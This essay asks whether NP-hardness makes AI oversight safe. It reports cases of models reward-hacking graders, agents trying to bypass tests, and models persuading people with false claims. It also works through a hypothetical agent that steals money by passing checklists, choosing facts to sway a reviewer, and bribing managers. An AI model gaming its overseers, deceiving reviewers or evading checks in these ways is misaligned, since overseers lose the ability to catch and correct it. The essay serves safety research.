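# Does NP-hardness protect AI oversight from attackers that use learned heuristics?

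## What is the argument from NP-hardness?

In AI oversight, an overseer outside an AI system checks the system's outputs and accepts or rejects each one. The overseer may be a person who reads a proposed plan, a second AI model that grades an answer, or a test suite that runs code. During training, developers turn the overseer's verdicts into the reward that shapes the system's behaviour. Once the system is in use, they let only accepted outputs take effect.

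The dangerous mistake for an overseer is to accept an output it should have rejected. An attacker is any AI system or optimisation process that searches for such an output. Hardness arguments are arguments that oversight is safe because this search is a computationally hard problem and will therefore fail. The version discussed here is based on NP-hardness, a concept from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size.

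### Why a system would look for the overseer's mistakes

A system can search for outputs that fool its overseer without any malicious intent. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many outputs, and training strengthens whatever earned reward. A bad output that the overseer accepts earns as much reward as a good one, and it may be easier to produce. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR AI, rated the resulting incentive to exploit the overseer as high for training on a learned model of human preferences and for scalable oversight, in which AI helpers check systems that people cannot check alone. It rated the incentive as low for systems that only copy demonstrations.

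*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in later experiments. Models were trained on medical and scientific questions against a single AI grader, and a stronger panel of graders, not used in training, also scored their answers. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together. Even then, the panel disputed 15 to 21 per cent of the newly credited points in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, though that share did not grow during training. So the quality of the overseer matters a great deal, but even a good one leaves some errors to find.

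*Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the AI judge into passing failed work until the developers added a check on style. In other cases, an agent tries to get past the checker because it thinks it can't complete the task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, includes a run in which the agent reached that conclusion after about 25 steps and switched to trying to bypass the tests. That attempt failed, as did all 132 of the bypasses that agents submitted in the audited runs, because the benchmark's designers had built in several layers of defence, including checks that set the reward to zero on signs of tampering.

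Defences like these address exploits that somebody has already thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that retraining a model after each discovered exploit cannot reliably stop it from using weaknesses that nobody foresaw. A barrier based on NP-hardness is meant to hold even against attacks the defender has not thought of.

### Problems, instances and NP-hardness

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that one can ask about many inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" An instance of the problem is the question asked about one particular input, such as "Is 91 prime?"

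The standard example in complexity theory is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, does some assignment of values make the whole formula true? In the restricted version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause offers three alternatives, of which at least one must hold. The alternatives are literals, meaning a variable or its negation. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, gives this instance, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

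(P ∨ Q ∨ R) ∧ (¬P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R) ∧ (P ∨ ¬Q ∨ S) ∧ (¬P ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬S)

The answer is yes, because every clause holds when P and Q are true and R and S are false. Checking this assignment requires looking at each clause once. Finding it could require trying all 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and each additional variable doubles that number.

The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most about nᵏ steps on inputs of length n, for some fixed k. Complexity theorists treat "polynomial time" as the formal counterpart of "efficient". The definition uses the worst-case running time, which Cook writes as T(n) = max t(w), where t(w) is the number of steps on input w and the maximum is over all inputs w of length n. An algorithm therefore doesn't run in polynomial time if even one input of each length takes it more than polynomially many steps.

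NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers are easy to check. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) defines a problem as being in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker M such that x is a yes-instance exactly when some short string w, called the witness, makes M(x, w) accept. For 3-SAT, the witness is a satisfying assignment. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

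A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B can therefore solve A quickly by translating each instance of A into B and solving that. It follows that if A has no fast method, neither does B. To show that B is hard, one therefore reduces a problem already believed hard to B. Reducing B to a hard problem does not show that B is hard.

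A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for all its instances would give P = NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT and 3-SAT have this property, and a year later Richard Karp used the result to add 20 more problems. Hundreds more followed, many of them from scheduling and routing. In *P Versus NP*, Karp later observed that most combinatorial problems arising in practice belong to this group and are "hence, in all likelihood, hard to solve". The argument from NP-hardness is the same natural inference applied to attacks on AI oversight. If finding an attack is NP-hard, then it is probably hard in practice.

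Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem. Average-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves more than a small share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. A heuristic is a method that often works but is not guaranteed to work on every instance. If P ≠ NP, then every NP-hard problem has worst-case hardness, but average-case hardness does not follow. Cook allows that P ≠ NP might hold while fast algorithms still handle "most" inputs of every problem in NP. This possibility is one of the five worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described.

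### A plan with 50 choices

Suppose an AI agent does a company's purchasing and is trying to send money to a recipient who should not have it. The agent can carry out the same theft in different ways, each defined by 50 yes/no choices, x₁ to x₅₀. For example, x₇ might be whether to use a new supplier, x₁₂ whether to split the payment into small invoices, and x₃₁ whether to get a second manager's signature.

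The overseer is a checklist. One of its checks rejects any plan that uses a new supplier and split invoices without a second signature. As a clause, that is

(¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₁₂ ∨ x₃₁)

and a plan passes this check if at least one of the three literals is true. Each such check throws out one plan in eight. A plan that passes the whole checklist is a satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables, and since every plan here is a theft, it is also a harmful plan that the overseer accepts.

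With 50 choices, there are 2⁵⁰ plans, or about 1.1 million billion. A computer that tested a billion plans a second would finish in 13 days, so 50 choices would not stop an attacker willing to try every plan. With 100 choices, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years, and the hardness argument relies on this rapid growth.

This is a toy model, since real overseers are not lists of three-part clauses and real plans are not strings of 50 bits. A human reviewer gets tired, an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same text, and neither publishes the rule it applies. A sensible company would also check where the money goes. The model is useful because the attacker's task in it is exactly a problem that complexity theorists understand well, which is the most favourable case for a hardness argument.

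### The argument in premises

1. To get a harmful output accepted, the attacker must solve problem X.
2. X is NP-hard.
3. P ≠ NP.
4. The attacker has bounded computing power, so it can run only efficient algorithms.
5. Therefore the attack fails.

In the purchasing example, X is the problem of finding a plan that passes a given checklist, for checklists with any number of choices. Premise 2 is then easy to prove, because every 3-SAT formula is a possible checklist, so a method that worked on all checklists would solve 3-SAT. The proof holds even though the attacker wants a plan and 3-SAT is only the question of whether one exists. As Cook explains, a fast algorithm for the yes-or-no question can also be used to find the assignment. The attacker sets the first variable to true, asks whether the formula can still be satisfied, switches the variable to false if it can't, and goes on to the next.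 Finding the whole plan this way takes about 50 questions.

Premise 2 is difficult to establish outside toy models. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) treated persuasion as choosing which facts to present so that a listener's belief in a claim rises above a threshold, and argued that this problem is NP-hard. In *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, Grastien (2025) found that the original proof fails and supplied a new one for the general case. An overseer who reads arguments is such a listener, so the result seems to establish premise 2.

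Premise 3 is a conjecture, though most complexity theorists believe it. It is still open after a year in which AI systems refuted stronger assumptions, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow called a settlement "far out of reach for man or machine". If P = NP, most of the cryptography on the internet would fail, so an oversight scheme that failed only in that case would rest on an assumption already in wide use.

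The first premise, that an attacker must solve X to get past oversight, can be false if the checker is flawed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that outside checking is reliable only when the checker's specification, coverage and implementation are all sound. If the purchasing software skips its checks on invoices in a foreign currency, the agent can steal the money without solving the 3-SAT problem, so the hardness of 3-SAT does not prevent the theft.

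But grant all four premises. The conclusion still does not follow, because premise 2 is about all instances of X and the conclusion is about one. Taken together, premises 2 to 4 give this:

*For every efficient attacker, there is some checklist on which it fails.*

The conclusion needs this:

*This attacker fails on the checklist that the company uses.*

The proof of NP-hardness showed that checklists can encode any 3-SAT formula, including any hard ones, but not that the company's auditors wrote a hard one. If each of their checks forbids some combination of actions, as the check on new suppliers does, then every clause contains at least one "not", and setting all 50 choices to "no" immediately gives a plan that passes.

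Others have pointed out the same mistake in related debates. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that NP-hardness rules out an algorithm for arbitrary instances, and concludes that it has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to the claim that AI can have only a modest effect on the world because most of the tasks it faces are NP-hard. It objects that the proofs concern general, exact solutions in the worst case. Wojtowicz also grants that cherry-picking facts is sometimes easy. The argument from NP-hardness therefore lacks a premise, that the attacker faces one of the hard instances, which would have to be defended separately, though none of this shows that attacks on overseers are easy.

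### The learned attacker

A learned attacker is the most direct test of this missing premise. It searches for outputs that the overseer wrongly accepts, using a learned heuristic, which is one that comes from training on many instances or that a model writes after getting feedback on many instances. Ordinary training also tends to produce this kind of attacker, since training a model against an overseer gives it practice at getting past that overseer.

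Such an attacker does not need a method that works on all checklists. If the same auditors write a new checklist every month, the lists will share patterns, such as rules the auditors favour and combinations that nobody thinks to forbid. An agent that has practised on last year's lists can exploit those patterns in this year's, even if it fails on another company's. Aaronson made a similar point about AI in general. He wrote that robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity, but would only need better "imperfect heuristics" than people have.

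There is some evidence that models do learn to predict their overseers in this way. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether coding models could predict what an automatic evaluator would accept, as distinct from what the task required. In the training environment studied, visible cheating appeared only after this ability became measurable.

The learned attacker also needs just one success. Even if it finds a passing plan for only 1 per cent of checklists, its chance of getting at least one theft through over 300 independent checklists is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the company shuts the agent down after three rejected plans, the chance drops to about 3 per cent, but that protection comes from the shutdown rule, not from NP-hardness. Guarantees from learning theory typically allow failures in a small fraction ε of cases and treat those cases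 as random. The alignment research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that in the worst case for safety, the model can choose where those failures occur.

Limiting the overseer's feedback may help the defender, because training needs something to reward. An attacker that receives a list of failed checks can train to reduce the number of failures, from 30 to 10 to none. If the overseer answers only yes or no, and nearly always no, an untrained attacker may have nothing to learn from. This difference comes from the feedback rather than from NP-hardness, since both overseers can use the same checklist and the same hardness proof can apply to both.

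## Which arguments about AI oversight appeal to computational hardness?

In the purchasing example, the attacker has to solve the hard problem. Researchers have also published hardness results about the overseer, who must check the outputs, and about the honest AI system, which is trying to follow its instructions. Only hardness for the attacker could protect oversight. If checking is hard for the overseer, more bad outputs get through. If an honest AI needs a lot of computation to show that its output is good, the overseer will find it harder to tell that AI from an attacker. This is a known worry about debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge.

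Two arguments are based on the computational hardness of the attacker's task. One is that persuasive messages are hard to find, and the other is that telling consistent lies takes more computation than telling the truth.

### Persuasion as a choice of facts

In Wojtowicz's model, a listener has in mind a set of possible worlds, each with a probability. The persuader wants to raise the listener's belief in a claim E, which is true in some of these worlds. Each fact rules out the worlds that are inconsistent with it. After the persuader reports a set R of facts, the listener believes the claim with probability

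π(E | R) = π(E and every fact in R) / π(every fact in R)

which is the claim's share of the probability that remains. The problem is to decide whether any selection of the available facts raises this number to a threshold p. The persuader can mislead only by leaving facts out, and the listener never asks what is missing.

Suppose a reviewer can think of eight equally likely explanations for a payment. Explanations 1 to 4 are innocent, 5 to 8 are fraudulent, and number 8 is true. The purchasing agent knows three facts. Fact A rules out explanations 1, 5 and 6, fact B rules out 5 and 7, and fact C rules out 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The reviewer approves the payment if she is at least 70 per cent sure it is innocent.

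| Facts reported | Innocent explanations left | Fraudulent explanations left | Belief that the payment is innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| A | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Each fact helps the agent on its own, but only A and B together get the payment approved, and adding C cancels their effect on the reviewer. The agent therefore can't judge the facts one at a time, and with n facts there are 2ⁿ possible selections.

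Wojtowicz argued that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. It belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed selection by calculating the fraction above. Wojtowicz wanted to explain why so many lawyers and advertisers work in persuasion, and why people accept arguments they would not have found themselves. Wojtowicz did not claim that the result makes AI oversight safe.

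The original proof of NP-hardness used a threshold of p = 1, at which the listener must be certain. Grastien showed that this case is in P. Reporting another fact can only rule out more worlds, so if some selection of facts rules out every world in which the claim is false, reporting all the facts does too. It is therefore enough to check the full set. True facts also never rule out the actual world, so at this threshold they cannot persuade a listener of a falsehood. If the original reduction had been correct, it would have proved P = NP. The error was to confuse a collection of sets that have no element common to all of them with a collection in which no two sets overlap.

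Grastien's new proof starts from the same problem as the old one, exact cover, which is to choose sets from a given collection so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. Each set becomes a fact. Each element has a world in which the claim is false, and the persuader must choose facts that rule out all of these worlds, so the corresponding sets must cover every element. But each fact also rules out some much less likely worlds in which the claim is true, one for each element of its set. Covering an element twice therefore slightly lowers belief in the claim, and Grastien chose the threshold so that even one overlap leaves that belief too low.

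The margin in this construction is tiny. Under Grastien's formulas, with 10 elements and sets that have 30 members in total, the threshold is 50.78 per cent and a selection with one overlap reaches 50.74 per cent. The proof establishes hardness for listeners who act on a difference of 0.04 percentage points. Instances with wider margins may also be hard, but this proof does not provide any. Other instances are easy, such as Wojtowicz's example of someone who uses a set of random measurements to argue that an average is high. A high measurement helps the persuader regardless of what else they report, so they can report just the high ones.

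### What happens when language models persuade people

Several very large experiments offer evidence on whether real listeners are more like the exact-cover instances or the measurements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 language models that argued for political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

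The same researchers also built a learned heuristic for persuasion. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average for open models and about 0.6 points for frontier models. It took the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The procedure chooses among the drafts on the basis of past conversations and never searches through all possible selections of facts.

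*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved attitudes by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Among participants who opposed the position at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The share who switched sides is the closest counterpart to the threshold in Wojtowicz's model, and an attacker that succeeded half the time would be a very serious threat.

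Again, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied. Real persuaders can therefore invent the facts they need, which Wojtowicz's persuader can't do.

In the payment example, fact C cancelled the effect of A and B, but in the experiments, more claims generally meant more persuasion. That is what one would expect if facts mostly add up, as the measurements do. The comparison is rough because Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why the number of claims matters. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. On either explanation, the model does not have to find a rare combination.

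An overseer's approval is an action as well as an opinion, and the two can differ. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 14,779 participants, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second study, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. But all eight strategies worked, with effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so a persuader who picked one at random would still have been effective.

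These experiments do not show how well an AI could persuade a trained auditor. The participants were paid survey takers who discussed political questions, whereas an auditor can consult records and has a reason to be suspicious. The effects on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. However, this fading would help little if the overseer had already approved the payment.

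The AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when it had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. A company could put the same limits on the messages that an agent sends to its reviewers. Any benefit would come from reviewers facing fewer claims at a time, not from the computational complexity of choosing those claims.

### The cost of a consistent lie

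True statements are automatically consistent with one another, since they describe the same world. A liar has to make each new lie consistent with the earlier ones and with everything the overseer already knows. Each question adds a constraint, and finding answers that meet all of them looks like a satisfiability problem. A long enough interrogation should therefore defeat any liar with bounded computing power.

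I̶n̶deed, there is some evidence that models work harder when they lie.

 

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care what is true. They counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out its answer. All three models used the fewest when playing the truth-teller. But the researchers had predicted that the bullshitter would use the fewest, because that role doesn't require finding the truth or hiding it. Some of the extra tokens may therefore come from working out how to play an odd role rather than from lying. Each answer was a single letter, and the researchers cleared the model's memory between questions, so no lie had to agree with an earlier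 one.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that deception is less stable than honesty. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work. The models chose the honest option more often when they reasoned first. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal activations reversed deceptive choices far more often than honest ones. These results are evidence about what these models tend to recommend, not about how much computation a lie takes, and a model that had learned to deceive might show the opposite tendency.

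Having to use twice as many tokens for every lie as for the truth would not stop an attacker. The argument works only if the computation needed to lie rises steeply with the number of questions, and a careful liar can avoid this. The purchasing agent can settle on one false story, for example that the payee is a supplier who repaired a pump, and answer every question as if it were true. Its answers will then agree with one another for the same reason that true answers do. The hard part is finding a story that fits whatever the overseer can check. The agent can make this easier by telling the truth about everything else and claiming not to know the details.

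### Hard problems for the overseer and the honest AI

Other authors have used complexity theory to argue that oversight faces serious problems. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considered an AI system that has to check whether it has understood its own rules. The rules contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints limit which meanings can go together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. Young proved that this is NP-complete by turning each variable of a 3-SAT formula into a term and each clause into a constraint. An honest AI that checks its own reading of the rules faces this difficulty. Young argues that an AI overseer also faces it when grading answers against a written list of principles, as in the training method called Constitutional AI.

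Young's example has three terms, each with two possible meanings. "Helpful" can mean doing what users request or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Under the example's two constraints, an AI that does what users request has to record the conversation, and an AI that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests. Young uses the 2³ = 8 combinations to illustrate how quickly the search grows. But five of the eight are consistent, and reading "helpful" as "serving best interests" satisfies both constraints by itself, just as answering "no" to all 50 choices satisfied the company's checklist. Also, because each constraint links only two terms, the problem belongs to a version of SAT that is in P.

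This argument has the same gap as the optimistic one, because the proof does not show that the rules a developer actually wrote are hard to check. Young nevertheless proposes that an AI that responds quickly to complex rules cannot have verified them completely. But complete verification is quick for an easy set of rules, such as the one above.

Young replies that safety depends on the worst case, because an adversary searches for the inputs on which verification fails. Young cites jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules, as examples. An overseer should not count on typical inputs, but a jailbreak only has to exploit a mistake in one model's learned shortcuts, and that mistake may occur on a computationally easy instance. Young offers no evidence that successful jailbreaks are hard instances. The same argument also applies to a defender, who could search for checklists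 that are hard for the attacker. In both cases somebody has to produce hard instances on purpose, and the proof of NP-hardness does not show how. Young also advises developers to write modular rules with little overlap, which assumes that they can avoid the hard instances.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. Yao argues, among other things, that it is coNP-complete to verify that a policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every input, is safe on all inputs. The class coNP is like NP, except that short witnesses exist for no-answers instead of yes-answers. Here the witness is a single unsafe input. Yao's proof converts any logical formula into a policy that is safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is true under all assignments.

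In a note on worst-case and average-case analysis, Yao grants that programmers use algorithms such as Quicksort, which is slow in the worst case but fast on average. Yao argues that advanced AI is different because a capable system will seek out edge cases and a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to demand that a policy be safe on its worst *input*, but the coNP-completeness result is about the worst *policy* that a verifier might have to check. A developer can meet the demand with a policy that is easy to verify. For example, a policy that refuses every request is safe on every input and trivial to verify, though it is also useless. The theorem does not settle the serious question of whether useful policies can be easy to verify.

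Yao extends the result to verification that tolerates some errors, provided that the tolerated error rate is below the smallest possible non-zero rate. For equally likely 100-bit inputs, this rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Yao places a standard of one failure in a billion within the intractable range, although it is far looser than this. About three billion random tests without a failure would establish that standard with 95 per cent confidence, which is demanding but possible. Random testing would still miss a flaw that only an attacker would trigger. Another of Yao's theorems addresses such a flaw, a backdoor hidden by cryptography, but it relies on the strength of the cryptography and not on coNP-completeness.

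Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proved lower bounds on how many bits humans and AI systems must exchange to agree. In this framework, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective differ by at most ε. Because the bounds concern communication, they hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. They apply to people and AI systems that are honestly trying to agree, whereas an attacker only needs the overseer to accept an output.

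The most general bound is MN² log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor. For one person, one AI, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, this is about 270 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only with enormous numbers of objectives or agents, so Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values. This bound, too, shows only that there are some objectives and starting beliefs for which every protocol needs this many bits.

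Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power, imitating ideal reasoners, could need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to reach even loose agreement. But that number is an upper bound for one particular procedure, and a better one might need far fewer steps.

A more worrying lower bound concerns rare events. If agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they can disagree about a state so improbable that the number of samples needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible states. Nayebi concludes that in a large enough state space, reward hacking, where an AI earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, is inevitable somewhere. But an attacker that explores by sampling will have just as much trouble finding such a state, unless it knows something about where to look. The overseer can use such knowledge too, and Nayebi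 recommends concentrating checks on the states that matter most for safety.

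## What does a proof of NP-hardness leave open?

Several of the arguments above use a theorem about a whole problem to make a prediction about one case. That inference has more than one gap, and an attacker needs to exploit only one.

### From some instances to this one

If P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness of the purchasing problem guarantees only that every efficient attacker fails on some checklist, which can be a different one for each attacker. Hardness can never make a single checklist safe from every efficient attacker. If some harmful plan passes a given checklist, then a very short program exists that just prints that plan. This program describes an attacker that has come across one passing plan and reuses it until the company changes the checklist. If no harmful plan passes, the checklist is safe even against unlimited computing power, so its safety doesn't depend on hardness.

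The instances on which an attacker fails can also be extremely rare. Suppose every checklist form begins with 50 boxes, and the checks printed below them apply only when all 50 are blank. If any box is ticked, every plan passes. Finding a passing plan is still NP-hard, because any 3-SAT formula can appear below 50 blank boxes. But if clerks tick the boxes at random, an attacker that submits any plan at all will succeed on all but one form in 2⁵⁰. Only average-case hardness would rule out an attacker with that success rate.

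Nobody would design such a form, but it shows how little the theorem rules out. P = NP would not guarantee a practical attack either. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm proving it could be too slow for anyone to use.

### How many choices are enough?

NP-hardness describes how a problem's difficulty grows, but it doesn't specify the size at which the problem becomes impractical to solve. The earlier figures for the purchasing example also assume exhaustive search, which an attacker would not normally use. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that solves any 3-SAT formula in about φⁿ steps, times the length of the formula, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. Paturi, Pudlak and colleagues (2005) analysed ResolveSat, a randomised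 algorithm that needs about 2^(0.386n) steps when the formula has at most one satisfying assignment.

The table gives the time each method would take at a billion steps a second. It counts only the main term of each running time, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

| Choices | Exhaustive search, 2ⁿ | Monien–Speckenmeyer, φⁿ | ResolveSat with at most one solution, 2^(0.386n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
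| 50 | 13 days | 28 seconds | less than a millisecond |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 25,000 years | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁴³ years | 2 × 10²⁵ years | 6 million years |

All three running times are exponential. If a company settled on 100 choices because 2¹⁰⁰ is an enormous number, one of these methods might still break its checklist in minutes. With 200 choices, even the fastest of them would take impractically long in the worst case. So size can protect an overseer, but the defender has to choose it based on the best known attack and leave a margin for better ones, as cryptographers do when they choose key lengths.

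### When a good solution is enough

Many NP-hardness proofs are about finding the best possible solution, but an attacker may accept a slightly worse one. Suppose the purchasing agent has prepared 100 fake invoices. Each would bring in some money and add some suspicion points, and the overseer investigates if the total points exceed a limit. Finding the most profitable set of invoices that stays within the limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

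The agent can get within 1 per cent of the maximum almost immediately:

1. It discards any invoice that would exceed the limit by itself.
2. It rounds each amount down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the largest remaining invoice. Every amount is now a whole number of units between 0 and 10,000, and no set of invoices can total more than a million units.
3. It goes through the invoices one at a time. For each possible total, it records the fewest suspicion points with which the invoices so far can reach that total.
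4. It picks the highest total whose suspicion points are within the limit.

This takes about 100 × 1,000,000 = 10⁸ updates, or a tenth of a second at a billion updates per second. Rounding loses at most one unit per invoice, so at most 100 units in total, or 1 per cent of the largest invoice. The best set brings in at least as much as the largest invoice, so the agent gives up at most 1 per cent of the best possible theft, and NP-hardness protects no more than that. For n invoices and a permitted loss of ε, the same method takes about n³/ε steps.

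Other problems are hard even to approximate. In Max-3-SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible. Setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, since a clause with three different variables fails under only one of their eight settings. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every such formula.

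Whether this helps the overseer depends on the pass mark. If the company accepts plans that pass 85 per cent of its checks, the agent can find one by choosing at random. If it requires 90 per cent, Håstad's theorem applies, and finding an acceptable plan is NP-hard even when a perfect one exists. If it requires every check, the original result for 3-SAT is enough to show NP-hardness. Lowering the pass mark can therefore remove the barrier, which in any case applies only to worst-case checklists.

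Even a proven limit on approximation may not matter to an attacker. Suppose either of two assigned managers can approve each payment, and the agent wants to bribe as few managers as possible while having one in every pair. This is the vertex cover problem. The agent can pick any pair without a bribed manager, bribe both, and repeat until every pair has one. It never bribes more than twice the minimum, because any solution must include at least one manager from each pair it picked.

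Theorists had long known that if the unique games conjecture were true, guaranteeing a ratio below 2, such as 1.99, would be NP-hard. OpenAI's models have now proved the conjecture, and there is a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). But an agent that can pay twice the minimum number of bribes does not need a better ratio.

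### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP does not imply that NP-hard problems take exponential time, though people often describe them that way. An algorithm that took n^(log₂ n) steps would not run in polynomial time, but at a billion steps per second it would finish a checklist with 100 choices in about five hours.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to rule out such algorithms. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) covers k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k literals. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. A defender who wanted an exponential barrier could have cited ETH, as hundreds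 of papers in complexity theory did.

In October 2026, AI models refuted both hypotheses. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the bound from OpenAI's paper. For every fixed k, its algorithm decides k-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of clauses and O(…) hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which is exactly what ETH ruled out. Anthropic reached the same bound in n independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Both companies checked their results in Lean.

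The structure of Anthropic's algorithm explains the unusual exponent. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables in which every two tables share a string of bits. To count the satisfying assignments, the algorithm sums over all the shared bits recursively. Each level of recursion squares the number of tables and multiplies the amount each shared bit adds to the exponent by about 1/√2. After L levels, the logarithm of the number of tables has grown by a factor of 2ᴸ, but the exponent has shrunk by a factor of only 2^(L/2). The exponent therefore shrinks by a factor of about the square root of a logarithm. Halving it takes two levels, which raise the number of tables to the fourth power.

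An improvement that grows this slowly is useless at ordinary sizes. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be about 2^(1.05n) for 50 variables, which is worse than exhaustive search, and 2^(0.90n) for a billion variables. The real constants are far larger. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version of the algorithm with the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The threshold for the version in the main text is about 2^(10 billion) variables.

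Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best known alternatives rather than with exhaustive search. For general 3-SAT, it would overtake them at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this estimate to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. No algorithm in a broad class that contains this recursion can gain anything below about 2 to the power of 6,000 variables, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea, not just better constants. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the refutation will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern SAT solvers.

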